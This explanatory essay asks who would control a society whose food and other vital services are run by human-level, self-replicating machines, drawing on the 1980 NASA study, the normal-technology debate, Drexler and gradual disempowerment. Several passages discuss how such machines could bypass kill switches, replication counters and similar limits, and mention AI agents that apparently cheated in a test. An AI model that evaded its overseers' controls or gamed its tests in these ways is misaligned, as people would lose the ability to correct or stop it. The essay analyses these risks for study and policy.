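# Who controls society when machines of human-level intelligence run its food supply and other vital functions

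## The question, and four kinds of control

Who would control a society whose food, power and transport depended on machines as able as people? The question is more about government than engineering, and writers have given four main answers. Some expect people in general to stay in charge, with the machines as their tools. Others expect the machines to end up in charge. A third group expects a few owners or officials to rule everyone else through the machines, and a fourth expects people and machines to share control under a settled arrangement.

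Vital functions are the services a population cannot live without for long: food, water, power, transport, health care and communications. The question rests on two assumptions.

The first is that human-level machines exist. A human-level machine is a machine, or a group of machines, that can do nearly all the mental and physical work people do, about as well as people do it. A program that writes excellent software but cannot free a jammed conveyor belt does not qualify, because it cannot do the physical work.

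The second is that the machines can build more of themselves. A self-replicating machine is a machine or system of factories that can build working copies of itself. Engineers describe how near a system comes to this by its closure, the share of its parts, materials and energy that it produces itself. A factory that makes its own frames and motors but buys its computer chips may have high closure by weight, but it will still stop when it can no longer get chips. Self-sufficiency is a stricter condition, in which machines could maintain, power and reproduce themselves indefinitely without human work.

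Human labour stops being a source of power only if both assumptions hold. If machines fall short of human ability, people have to do the remaining jobs and can refuse to do them. If machines cannot reproduce, they wear out, and the people who make spare parts can bargain.

Neither assumption determines alignment, which is the degree to which a machine or institution pursues what people want. A machine that serves its owner perfectly may still serve the owner's neighbours badly.

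### Why food is the hardest case

People cannot put off eating for long, as they can put off buying a car, and a government that fails to provide food can soon attend to nothing else. Thirst kills faster than hunger, but water has a shorter supply chain, and in an emergency people can carry and boil it. Food is also very slow to produce. Winter wheat takes most of a year from sowing to harvest, so nobody can replace a lost crop before the next season. Until then people live on stocks and imports.

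The food supply also depends on the other vital functions. Tractors need fuel, mills need electricity, bakeries need clean water, and shops need lorries and a way to take payment. A long failure in any of these disrupts the supply of bread.

People who object to the machines that feed them must find another source of food before they act on that objection, while people who dislike machine-made furniture can stop buying it and use what they already have.

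### Four kinds of control over a loaf of bread

Being "in charge" of a system can mean at least four things. Operation is running the system day to day, such as deciding when to sow, how hot to keep the oven and which lorry goes where. Ownership is property in the system, with the right to sell it and take the profit. Legal authority is the right to give it binding orders. The power to stop it is the ability to halt the system and bear the result. Someone who could cut off a bakery's electricity but would starve a week later has little of this power.

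Bread shows how these fit together. Suppose, using round figures for illustration, that a million people in a region each eat 200 grams of bread a day, or 200 tonnes in total. If a tonne of wheat gives three quarters of a tonne of flour, and a tonne of flour makes a tonne and a third of bread, the mills must grind 200 tonnes of wheat a day, or 73,000 tonnes a year. At a yield of 3.5 tonnes a hectare, that takes about 21,000 hectares of land.

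In a typical market economy today, many people operate this chain. Farmers sow, spray and harvest. Merchants dry and store the grain, millers grind it, and bakers work overnight so that drivers can deliver the bread by morning. Much of the equipment is automatic, but staff set, clean and repair it. Farmers, landlords, grain companies, bakery firms and supermarkets own parts of the chain. The state has legal authority over it, so inspectors can close a dirty bakery and ministers may be able to ration flour in an emergency. The power to stop the chain is spread among many groups. Drivers can strike, a power company can cut off the electricity, and a government can order a halt, but they all need bread too, so none can keep the chain stopped for long.

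Suppose that machines now do every step. Driverless tractors sow and harvest, and other machines run the silos, mills, ovens and lorries. Machines also repair the machines and build their replacements. Operation has passed entirely from people to machines. The region may keep a control room with a few staff, which would be a form of human oversight, meaning that a person watches an automated system and may correct, overrule or stop it. On paper, nothing else has changed. The title deeds list the same owners, and the same parliament makes the food law.

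Even so, the power to stop the food supply chain has shifted without anyone voting on it. After a generation, few people in the region know how to run a mill. The region has lost its manual fallback, which is the ability to keep a service going by hand when its automatic control fails or is switched off. Parliament still has the authority to order a shutdown, but it would then have to feed a million people from silos of unground wheat, with few people who know how to mill it.

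Four different parties can also hold the four kinds of control. Suppose a foreign investment fund owns the fields, mills and bakeries, and the manufacturer of the machines, in a third country, can disable the machines by withholding software they need to start.

| Kind of control | Who holds it | What that party cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | The machines | Sell the business or change the law |
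| Ownership | The investment fund | Bake a loaf, or lawfully ignore a rationing order |
| Legal authority | The regional parliament | Produce bread if the machines do not respond to its orders |
| Power to stop it | The manufacturer abroad | Lawfully sell the bakeries or set food policy |

The manufacturer has the power to stop the chain because its own staff get their bread elsewhere. Parliament could also stop it by cutting the electricity, but its voters would go hungry. Each of the four parties could claim, with some justification, to control the region's bread. Saying that people "remain in control" of a machine therefore means little unless we know which people and which kind of control.

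### The NASA summer study of 1980

An American study of automation for space missions reached these questions as early as 1980. In 1977 and 1978, a NASA working group under the astronomer Carl Sagan concluded that the agency was 5 to 15 years behind the leading edge of computer science. A 1979 workshop considered what very advanced automation could do for space missions, and NASA decided to fund a larger study the next summer, jointly with the American Society for Engineering Education. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), 65 scientists, engineers, professors and NASA staff took part. The study ran from June 23 to August 29, 1980, at the University of Santa Clara in California, and cost less than $1 million.

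The study's leaders had informally decided to avoid the controversial subject of fully self-replicating machines, but NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, joined the discussions in the third week and insisted that the group address it directly. Four participants (Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen) then left their assigned team and formed a new one. Freitas later edited the study's report and co-wrote its history, so much of what is known about this episode comes from one of the four.

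The four designed a factory for the Moon that would run without workers, take new instructions from Earth and build copies of itself from local materials, starting with a 100-ton "seed". Freitas and Merkle recount that NASA's next leadership chose not to fund the plan.

Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the study's published report, give two reasons why a design for a lunar factory led to political questions. First, a device that could use itself intelligently, with very little human intervention, seemed to them closer to a partner than to a tool. Second, they expected much the same thing to happen on Earth even without a lunar programme. If industrial automation continued in the same direction, they argued, a whole national industry would become automatic and would in practice be a self-replicating system, needing little human labour. They thought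 people could eventually deal with the economic upheaval, but that the transition would be "excruciatingly painful".

Their questions touch on all four kinds of control, although they did not separate them. On operation, they describe remote factories that find their own materials, decide when to build copies and repair themselves. On ownership, they ask what should happen if a country leases a parent machine from another country and builds offspring from its own soil. The offspring might go back to the lessor, or stay in return for royalties. On the power to stop, they propose a signal from Earth that would cut the factory's main power line, but doubt whether this would work on a machine able to inspect and rebuild itself. On legal authority, they ask whether intelligent machines might themselves count as legal persons, and therefore as slaves.

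Freitas and Gilbreath quote a 1974 warning by the writer Wesley that machines "will make carbon-based life extinct". They consider this too pessimistic and say that the outcome is unknown. They list four possibilities: people could dominate the machines, the machines could dominate people, the two could live apart as separate species, or they could form a partnership, which the report calls a symbiotic relationship. They find the partnership most exciting, but say that it would make humankind part of a larger system.

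The team gives no odds for any of the four kinds of control and does not argue that partnership is the most likely. It had little time to study social questions, and the report presents its whole discussion of them as a blueprint for further study. That discussion is best read as a list of possibilities that engineers drew up in one summer.

The list fits the case of food imperfectly. It treats "people" as a single party, so it omits the case in which a few people use machines to dominate the rest. Living apart is easy to picture when the machines are on the Moon, but a population fed by machines on Earth can do so only if it first learns to feed itself again. The list also leaves out speed, and domination need not involve a revolt. Later writers use the term gradual disempowerment for a slow path in which humans lose influence over the economy, state and culture as machines replace people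 in them.

### How far the assumptions hold in late 2026

No AI system runs a country's food supply. In 2026, machines do some kinds of desk work very well and some kinds of crop growing in closely controlled conditions, but people still do most of the other work.

*Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 essay by Jack Clark, gathers the public evidence on how well AI systems do desk work. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells AI systems, so he has an interest in the subject, though much of his evidence comes from outside the company. He concludes that AI systems can write code for almost any program and can work alone on tasks that would take a person tens of hours. One of his main measures, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes half the time. This rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12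 hours in early 2026. METR has since put a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its current tests can reliably measure.

Those numbers are remarkable, but they fall well short of the first assumption. The tasks are all done on computers, and succeeding half the time is not good enough for a vital function such as food delivery.

The second assumption is further from being true, at least in its physical half. Clark estimates at least a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. That would be replication in software, but the successor would still need chips, buildings and electricity, which depend on human work at many points. Clark also expects delays where fast digital work meets the slow physical world.

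Automation is long established in some vital functions and new in others. For decades, software on large electricity grids has calculated how much each power station should produce, while control-room operators watch and may overrule it. Large warehouses use robots to move shelves and sort parcels, but still need people to handle awkward items, clear jams and make repairs.

Field farming has begun to follow. *The rise of the autonomous farm* (Kreutzer, 2026) describes tractors that till without a driver while the farmer supervises through an app. Kreutzer works for the tractor maker John Deere, and his article presents the technology as keeping farmers in control. That seems fair for tillage, since the farmer no longer steers but keeps the right to call the machine off, though tillage is among the simpler jobs on a farm.

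Greenhouses have gone further because sensors and valves already control their climate. Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II* reports a trial in which researchers in the Netherlands grew cucumbers in three identical greenhouses from January to May 2026. A "digital twin" ran one greenhouse. This simulation of the greenhouse and its crop takes in fresh sensor data, tests control actions on a virtual plant and picks the best. An AI algorithm trained on thousands of simulated runs controlled another. Growers and other experts ran the third from a dashboard of data, and went inside only afterwards to check their judgment against the plants. The digital twin controlled climate and water effectively, and the growers' greenhouse produced as planned. The project's summary does not include an assessment of the AI algorithm.

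The project's long-term aim is a greenhouse that needs no grower to steer climate or irrigation, but in the trial planned for 2027 the digital twin will support growers, who will remain in control. Trials have produced conflicting results on whether machines already do the job better. Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS validation trial confirms the feasibility of autonomous control in greenhouses* describes an earlier trial in which the compartment run by human growers made the highest net profit. HortiDaily's *AI outperforms conventional cherry tomato growing by 9.6%* reports the opposite result from a North American comparison of two compartments of 482 square metres each, but the claim comes from Koidra, whose system won.

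The closest thing to a food chain without human hands is a lettuce farm near Oslo. Point.md's *Полностью роботизированную фирму запустили в Норвегии*, a Russian-language news report, quotes a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF as saying that nobody touches the lettuce from sowing until the customer opens the packet. Machines regulate light, temperature, ventilation and water, and fast varieties are ready in a little over two weeks. Machines do operate this farm, but it is a sealed building growing a crop with too few calories to feed a region, and 21,000 hectares of wheat could not be grown on lit shelves in the same way.

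Language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, have managed crops too, on a much smaller scale. In Boise, Idaho, the developer Martin DeVido connected Anthropic's model Claude to a tomato plant named Sol. HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement* reports that the model adjusted the plant's environment with no person directly involved in its daily care. DeVido's own account, *CLAUDE + SOL* (@d33v33d0), says that the run lasted 100 days and the plant bore fruit. The main technical problem was that 100 days of sensor readings would exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once. DeVido solved this with a "sleep" tool, which the model used after each round of readings and actions to write a short summary, set the time of its next waking and discard everything else.

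DeVido's trial with one tomato plant illustrates the four kinds of control, though it cannot show whether a language model grows food better or worse than a person. "Claude is completely in charge of a living organism," DeVido told Semafor in May 2026 (*Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it*). He meant operation, and Claude handles only part of that, since DeVido plants the seedlings himself. He also owns the equipment, and he can switch it off whenever he likes and buy tomatoes at a shop. He would lose that freedom if a million people depended on the system for their meals.

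A project to grow corn with AI shows how much physical work people still have to do. *Can AI Grow Corn?* (Xu, 2026) profiles Farmer Fred, an agent that the entrepreneur Seth Goldstein built on Anthropic's Claude Code to sell sweet corn at a New York market by August 2, 2026. The agent exists only online, so its job is to find and coordinate farmers, truckers and market staff who are willing to grow, haul and sell the corn.

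## The view that people stay in charge

The physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a world built by self-replicating machines in a lecture at Birkbeck College, London, on May 16, 1972, eight years before NASA's summer study (*The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, 2002). He assumed that during the twenty-first century engineers would learn to build a single "egg machine". With the right program, the egg and its descendants would grow into an industrial complex able to take on economic tasks of any size. It could build cities and power stations, plant gardens, launch spaceships or raise chickens.

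Dyson wrote one sentence about who would be in charge: "The overall programs and their execution will remain always under human control." He gave no argument for it, though his comparison with living cells suggests one. A cell keeps its instructions (DNA) apart from the machinery that carries them out (proteins), and he expected the machines to keep software apart from machine tools in the same way. People could then let the machines do the construction and keep the programming for themselves. He thought that near the Sun the machines would be "obedient slaves" but people would live in "giant bureaucracies", and those who wanted to live as they pleased would move out to the comets.

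Freitas and Merkle offer a second argument, based on farming. People have lived with self-replicating organisms for thousands of years and get nearly all their food from them, including crops, livestock and the microbes that make cheese and beer. Freitas and Merkle see every reason to expect the same success with machines. The precedent is real, but none of these organisms understands the farm as well as the farmer does. Anyone who expects people to stay in charge has to explain why machines as capable as people would not gain as much control.

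### Ability and power

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), give the fullest recent explanation of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but remained tools. They call AI a tool that "we can and should remain in control of", and they think staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They offer the view as a description of AI today, a prediction for the foreseeable future and a recommendation, which could still be right if the prediction failed.

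Supporters of this view rely mainly on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, while power is its ability to change the world around it, which depends on what it has access to. A program might plan a country's wheat harvest better than any ministry, but it has no power over the harvest until someone connects it to the tractors, gives it a budget and lets its orders stand. They conclude that people can let capability grow while controlling what these systems have access to.

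Narayanan and Kapoor list familiar tools for guarding human control: auditing, fail-safes (which put a system into a safe state when something breaks), circuit breakers (which halt it when its behaviour leaves an allowed range) and the rule of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires. In a flour mill, the program that sets the gap between the rollers could not buy grain, unlock the doors or edit its own software.

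The second part of their case is that technology spreads slowly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) divides the process into four stages: a new capability, products that use it, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around it. The last stage takes decades. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. Over 40 years they learned that they could take electric power to any part of a building, so they rearranged the factory around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers.

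A slow handover gives people many chances to object. If a region automates its bread supply over thirty years, its parliament can inspect the driverless tractors before it licenses automated mills. A slow handover does not guarantee that people stay in charge, however, because they can also lose control slowly, a process called gradual disempowerment.

There is also evidence that today's general-purpose systems are not ready to run a vital function alone. Narayanan and his team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might do the same 70 percent of tasks correctly every time, and a mill could give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. Or it might fail unpredictably on any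 task three times in ten, and the mill could hardly use it.

Narayanan concludes from this that, as of 2026, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without people. Food production is high-stakes work, so whoever automates it must either use single-purpose machines, as the Norwegian lettuce farm does, or have a person work alongside a general-purpose one. Narayanan hopes that reliability will improve. If it does, unreliability will no longer be a reason to keep people involved.

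In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that a growing share of human work would consist of controlling AI. Narayanan now compares the future office worker to a crane operator, who lifts nothing himself but decides what goes where. For example, he says that writing code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. AI is shrinking that third, he says, while the work of deciding what to build, testing it and taking responsibility for it is, if anything, growing. He adds that the number of radiologists has grown since the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would almost disappear within five years.

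These examples show that jobs can survive automation. They are weaker evidence that people stay in control, since a person can work alongside a machine and decide very little.

### Many services in place of one agent

Narayanan and Kapoor would limit what a capable machine can reach, while K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, would avoid building a single all-capable machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. The collection can do anything because one of its services develops new ones, but no single system needs to be able to do everything.

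In the bread region, one service would forecast demand, a second would plan lorry routes and a third would run the ovens. A fourth would design better oven controllers when people asked for them. None would have "feed the region" as its own goal. Agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, would still exist, but as one kind of product among others.

Drexler argues that developers can make AI services easier to control by restricting the information and resources each one receives and by having services check one another's work. He also distinguishes between taking part in a process, guiding it and monitoring it. People can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loop, so human oversight need not cause the delays that are the usual reason for removing people.

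His boldest claim is that general agents "offer no compelling value", since services can do the same work. This is plausible for a bakery that wants bread, but less plausible for an investor who specifically wants an open-ended agent that can make money without being told how.

The systems now on sale fall somewhere between the two models. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of a few dozen AI agents had built a working computer operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They found that the agents had specialised roles and that one was assigned to catch cheating. Google had added anti-cheating measures after agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run. It released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody outside the company can check the result. If Google's account is accurate, the division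 of labour looks much like Drexler's, but it apparently did not prevent cheating by itself.

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his report's model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. He had warned in 2019 that such services could help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also wrote that the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" needed further study. Such behaviors seem the most serious of these risks for a food supply, because hundreds of bounded services that order from, schedule and repair one another might together behave like an agent that nobody designed.

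### Limits built into the machines

Ordinary software controls do not cover how many self-replicating machines there will be. Engineers have proposed several ways to keep both the machines and their number under human control.

NASA's team considered a preset limit on the number of copies. A simple way to do this would be to give the first factory a counter set to ten. It builds two copies, sets their counters to nine, and builds no more. Each copy also builds two, with counters set one lower than its own, until the counter reaches zero and building stops. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024, or 2,047 factories, whereas without the counter the next generation would add another 2,048.

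The limit holds only if every factory copies the counter correctly and none alters it. It must also apply to the network's total. Freitas and Merkle recall "Autofac", a 1955 story by Philip K. Dick in which each automatic factory keeps to its own territory while the network expands without limit. Because tractors wear out, the counter in a food system would also have to allow replacements, and someone would have to confirm that the old machine was scrapped.

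The team can cut the power remotely however many copies there are. Every part of the factory depends on that power, so whoever sends the signal does not need to understand what the factory is doing. On the Moon, this would end an experiment with little loss, but on Earth it would also stop the ovens that make people's food.

In the broadcast design, a central station holds the full description that an ordinary self-replicating machine carries inside itself, as a seed does. The station transmits the description step by step, and each machine carries out one instruction and waits for the next. If the station stops transmitting, the machines stop, and a stolen machine does nothing. But a region could lose its wheat if the link broke at harvest time, and whoever runs the station controls the machines' operation and holds much of the power to stop them. If machines come to write the instructions,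 people face the original problem of control again and also have a station to guard.

The "vitamin" design leaves the instructions in place and withholds a material. The machine needs a part, chemical or fuel that it cannot make and that does not occur in nature, much as the human body needs vitamins it cannot make. People manufacture the vitamin and decide how much to release. In effect, the designers deliberately keep closure below 100 percent. If every new tractor needs one sealed controller and people release 500 controllers a year, the machines can build at most 500 tractors a year, plus one for each controller they have stockpiled. A large stockpile weakens people's control, so the supplier has to track stockpiles as well as deliveries.

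Freitas and Merkle helped turn these ideas into a code of conduct, the Foresight Guidelines, which members of the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing completed in 1999 and 2000. The guidelines cover molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of goods by machines that place individual molecules. Their central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They also recommend broadcast or vitamin dependence, built-in expiry dates, and audit trails of each replication.

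Under the guidelines, if a machine has to carry its own blueprint, the designers should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole. A living cell with a small error in its DNA often survives and passes the error on, and evolution works through such errors. With an error in its encrypted blueprint, however small, the machine would get gibberish and build nothing. Freitas and Merkle report that Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the guidelines, which he otherwise thought "a bit too cautious".

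The guidelines were voluntary. They recommended legal liability and criminal penalties for misuse, and suggested cheaper insurance for companies that complied. In June 2000, Zyvex, which employed both Freitas and Merkle, became the first company to support them. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of whether self-replicating devices needed safety standards, but the final law called only for a one-time study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

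### Machines that can rebuild themselves

Freitas and Merkle believe that engineers can make replicators "inherently safe", meaning that the machines cannot survive mutation or evolve, and do not compete with living things for resources. Their safeguards deal well with accidents, but a human-level machine can read its own design and change it on purpose.

This is why the NASA team doubted its own power switch. Such a machine could run a new cable around the switch, and could reset a counter as easily. The broadcast and vitamin designs are harder to defeat because the machine needs something kept outside it, which rewiring can't supply. It would have to write its own instructions or learn to make the vitamin. A human-level machine could do either given the tools, materials and time, so these designs protect people only as long as people withhold them.

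The engineering controls therefore depend on the distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor draw. The controls have to ensure that the machines never receive the means to do something, because they cannot rely on the machines being unable to do it. One way to do this, which Drexler suggests, is to separate design from production. One service would design factories but have none to run, and another would run the factory but have no authority to redesign it. He argues that in a world already full of capable services, an agent able to rewrite itself would be easier to build but less useful. If he is right, owners would have little reason to combine design and production, though a single owner who disagreed could still do so.

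### Competition

An owner might disagree because limits cost money. Suppose two firms run self-replicating factories that can double in number every year. One accepts a rule that people must inspect and approve each doubling, which adds six months each time. After six years, the firm without inspections has 64 factories for every one it started with, and the other has 16. The firm without inspections also sells cheaper bread, and customers who look only at price may never learn why.

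The Foresight Guidelines anticipated that some firms and governments would refuse the rules, and recommended denying them access to patents, technology and markets. That works if those who follow the rules are the larger group. Freitas and Merkle would go further and outlaw unsafe replicators nationally and internationally. They would defend against criminals and rogue states with mechanical versions of the defences people already use against harmful organisms, and they expect these to work at least as well. They offer no test of this, and probably no one could have run one in 2004.

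Some of the people most confident of human control doubt that restricting access to AI would work. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted much of the "normal technology" view but thought AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 that such restrictions are brittle. They argued that AI has no bottleneck as hard to get around as the need for enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, and that rival states can match the best systems within months. They would rather spread defences across society.

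That exchange was about misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it bears on replicators too. The software of a self-replicating factory would probably leak like any other software. But the factory also needs metal and chips, and a scarce part may be easier to police than a file. If so, the vitamin design has a better chance of surviving in a competitive world than the broadcast design.

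Drexler thinks competition does less damage than people fear, because it gives firms "little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems". A combine harvester has to stop within a second when a child runs into the field, which is too fast for a person to control remotely. A committee has time to decide which crops a country should grow next year. Firms gain a lot by automating urgent decisions but little by automating strategic ones, since a machine that can make a strategic plan can just as well present several and let people choose. Drexler concedes that competition may also favour advisory systems whose messages are "perversely appealing". If a committee always picks the plan its adviser made most attractive, its authority is only formal. Evidence is needed to show how often human supervisors change outcomes.

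### The argument in 2026

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept that change will be slow at first. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that gradual effects do not prove that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, or show anything about what things will look like in 50 years. oliviahelens also asks whether there will always be new jobs to move to once robots can do all human labour. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues similarly that people turned to brain work when machines replaced muscle in the Industrial Revolution, but that it is unclear what they would turn to when machines replace brain work too.

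The objection applies to the crane-operator forecast because supervising machines is also work, and a human-level machine could do it about as well as a person. The crane would then lift just as well without an operator, who would stay in the cab because people want someone there.

Narayanan replied in his Seoul keynote of July 2026 that people's performance in most tasks depends much more on their knowledge and tools, including AI, than on their biology. He therefore sees the contest as one between people equipped with AI and AI acting alone, and he thinks people can win it. But he says human control is "not guaranteed" and may become impossible in some distant future.

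Some researchers imagine AI systems that own companies and hire and fire people, and hope that alignment will make this safe. Narayanan calls such a future "already dystopian", aligned or not, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. He wants laws and policies to prevent it, and expects the fight to be hard. This is a different kind of claim from the 2025 forecast. It is consistent with the earlier statement that no drastic policy is necessary, since a law that bars machines from owning companies is fairly ordinary company law. But it means that people stay in charge because they insist on it, and the slow spread of technology will not protect a country that stops insisting.

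Narayanan also says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for example through AI systems that build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that success in a laboratory would not put everyone out of work, because the main obstacles lie outside it, in regulation, unreliable products and knowledge that nobody has written down. An August 2026 essay, listed among Narayanan and Kapoor's recent work in *At a glance*, reports that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Its evidence comes from two case studies, a thin basis for predicting the next few years.

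He describes a danger in his own working life, the "dependence spiral", that would matter a great deal to a region fed by machines. People are most tempted to use AI for tasks they have not mastered, and by doing so they lose what little skill they had. His remedy is to learn a task before automating it. He manages this by spending ten hours a week on learning, but a region that wanted to remember how to mill flour would have to keep paying people to practise a trade the machines had made unnecessary.

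The defenders say little about what happens after that. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes a world in which people still direct the machines, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they decline to picture what lies beyond it. They think trying would be as futile as trying to predict electricity would once have been, and that people will be better placed to prepare when that later world arrives. Their forecast therefore doesn't cover a region whose machines already grow the wheat, bake the bread and build their own replacements.

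## The view that machines end up in charge

Writers who expect machines to end up in charge describe two routes. In the first, dependence, people willingly leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until people can no longer take those decisions back. In the second, seizure, machines take control against the will of the people who built them. Many people find one route believable and the other far-fetched.

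### Dependence, from Butler to Bill Joy

The worry about dependence is some eighty years older than the electronic computer. In June 1863, Samuel Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution to engines and clocks in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, argued that people were giving machines a self-regulating power that would one day do for machines what intellect does for human beings. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote. He thought people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live more comfortably than before.

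Butler called for "war to the death" against machines, though he may have been partly ironic, according to the philosophy site Integral World. To readers who thought such a war impossible, he replied that if people could no longer destroy their machines, their servitude had already begun. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he imagined a country that had fought a civil war over the use of machines and scrapped its modern machinery.

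He expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. The comparison with horses is less comforting if human-level machines build and repair one another, because they would no longer need people for that work, just as farmers who bought tractors had little reason to keep their horses.

In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), nobody rules, but everyone depends on a worldwide Machine that has no plans for them. People live alone in underground rooms, where it supplies food, air and music at the press of a button. Each attendant knows only a small part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. When it begins to fail, people put up with bad food and stale air because they know no other way to live. They have lost the ability to repair it or to leave, so they die when it stops.

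Freitas and Gilbreath, of the 1980 NASA team, noted that many people took comfort in thinking they could always pull the plug on a machine, and asked whether Americans could "unplug" the Social Security Administration, which pays their state pensions. They thought that once a society has reorganised itself around a technology, retreat is difficult, often unwise and sometimes impossible.

Most technologists know the argument from *Industrial Society and Its Future* (Kaczynski, 1995). Theodore Kaczynski was an American mathematician who had taught at Berkeley and then moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23. He offered to stop if newspapers published his manifesto, which appeared in September 1995 under the initials FC. Federal agents arrested him the following year, and he died in prison in 2023. He wanted to destroy industrial society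 and accepted that a sudden collapse would kill many people, because the world could no longer feed its population without advanced technology.

A reader can judge the argument in paragraphs 172 and 173 of the manifesto apart from all this. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. Either people keep control of the machines, in which case he expects a tiny elite to hold that control, or the machines make their own decisions. He expects people to let machines make more of the decisions because the results are better, rather than to hand over power deliberately or have the machines seize it. Meanwhile, he argues, society will grow more complex, until no person can make the decisions that keep it running. By then people will depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

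Each step is voluntary, and most are sensible. Suppose a farmer in the bread region lets a machine choose his sowing dates and gets more wheat, and his neighbours copy him. Thirty years later, a single plan covers two thousand fields, and the machine adjusts it daily for the weather, the grain price and the state of the mills. An official who distrusted the plan could not draw up another by hand before the sowing season ended.

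The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it there before he realised who had written it. He quoted it again in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but found merit in the reasoning. Joy's own greatest fear was self-replication, which he saw as the danger common to robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and he urged researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

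Kaczynski argues that if people cannot switch the machines off, the machines are in effective control. This step needs more support than he gives it. No country could switch off its electricity grid for a year, but nobody thinks the grid governs the country, because engineers can redirect it while it runs. Similarly, if the people of the bread region can tell their machines to grow barley instead of wheat, and the machines do it, the people are still in control, even though they could not survive a shutdown. Dependence puts machines in charge only if people also lose the ability to direct them, and that loss matters most if the machines' decisions drift away from what people want.

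### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to expect such a drift even if every single machine does what its operator asks. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
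3. As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can turn money into favourable laws, and the laws into more money.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

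The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government that wants bridges needs engineers, so it builds schools. A general who orders his troops to fire on a crowd needs soldiers willing to do it. Few people think of this dependence as a form of control, because nobody has lived in a society without it.

The American economy depends heavily on people as workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of national income at around 60 percent and say it has been remarkably stable for more than a century, though some official measures show a decline since about 2000. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. These figures overlap because people pay for much of what they buy with their wages. If machines take over the work, wages shrink, and people lose much of their influence as customers unless governments redistribute income on a scale no country has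 tried.

Kulveit and his colleagues see several pressures to replace people with machines. A firm that insists on close human supervision loses business to a faster one. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy a trained program for the price of the computing power. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but have few such costs for machines. People also react to automation before it arrives. A nineteen-year-old who expects machines to run the flour mills will not train as a miller, and no mill owner will pay to train her. A region may therefore run short of millers years before the machines are ready, which gives it another reason to automate quickly.

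On this view, people's disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, their share of economic influence falls, though they may remain rich or become richer. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

Some invented figures show how one could turn into the other. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people's spending accounts for 70 of them. The economy grows tenfold, to 1,000 units, while people's share of the spending falls to 14 percent. They now spend 140 units, twice as much as before, and most of them feel prosperous. Then machine-run firms start bidding for farmland and electricity, and the price of bread rises fivefold. People's money now buys only two fifths as much bread as it did at the start.

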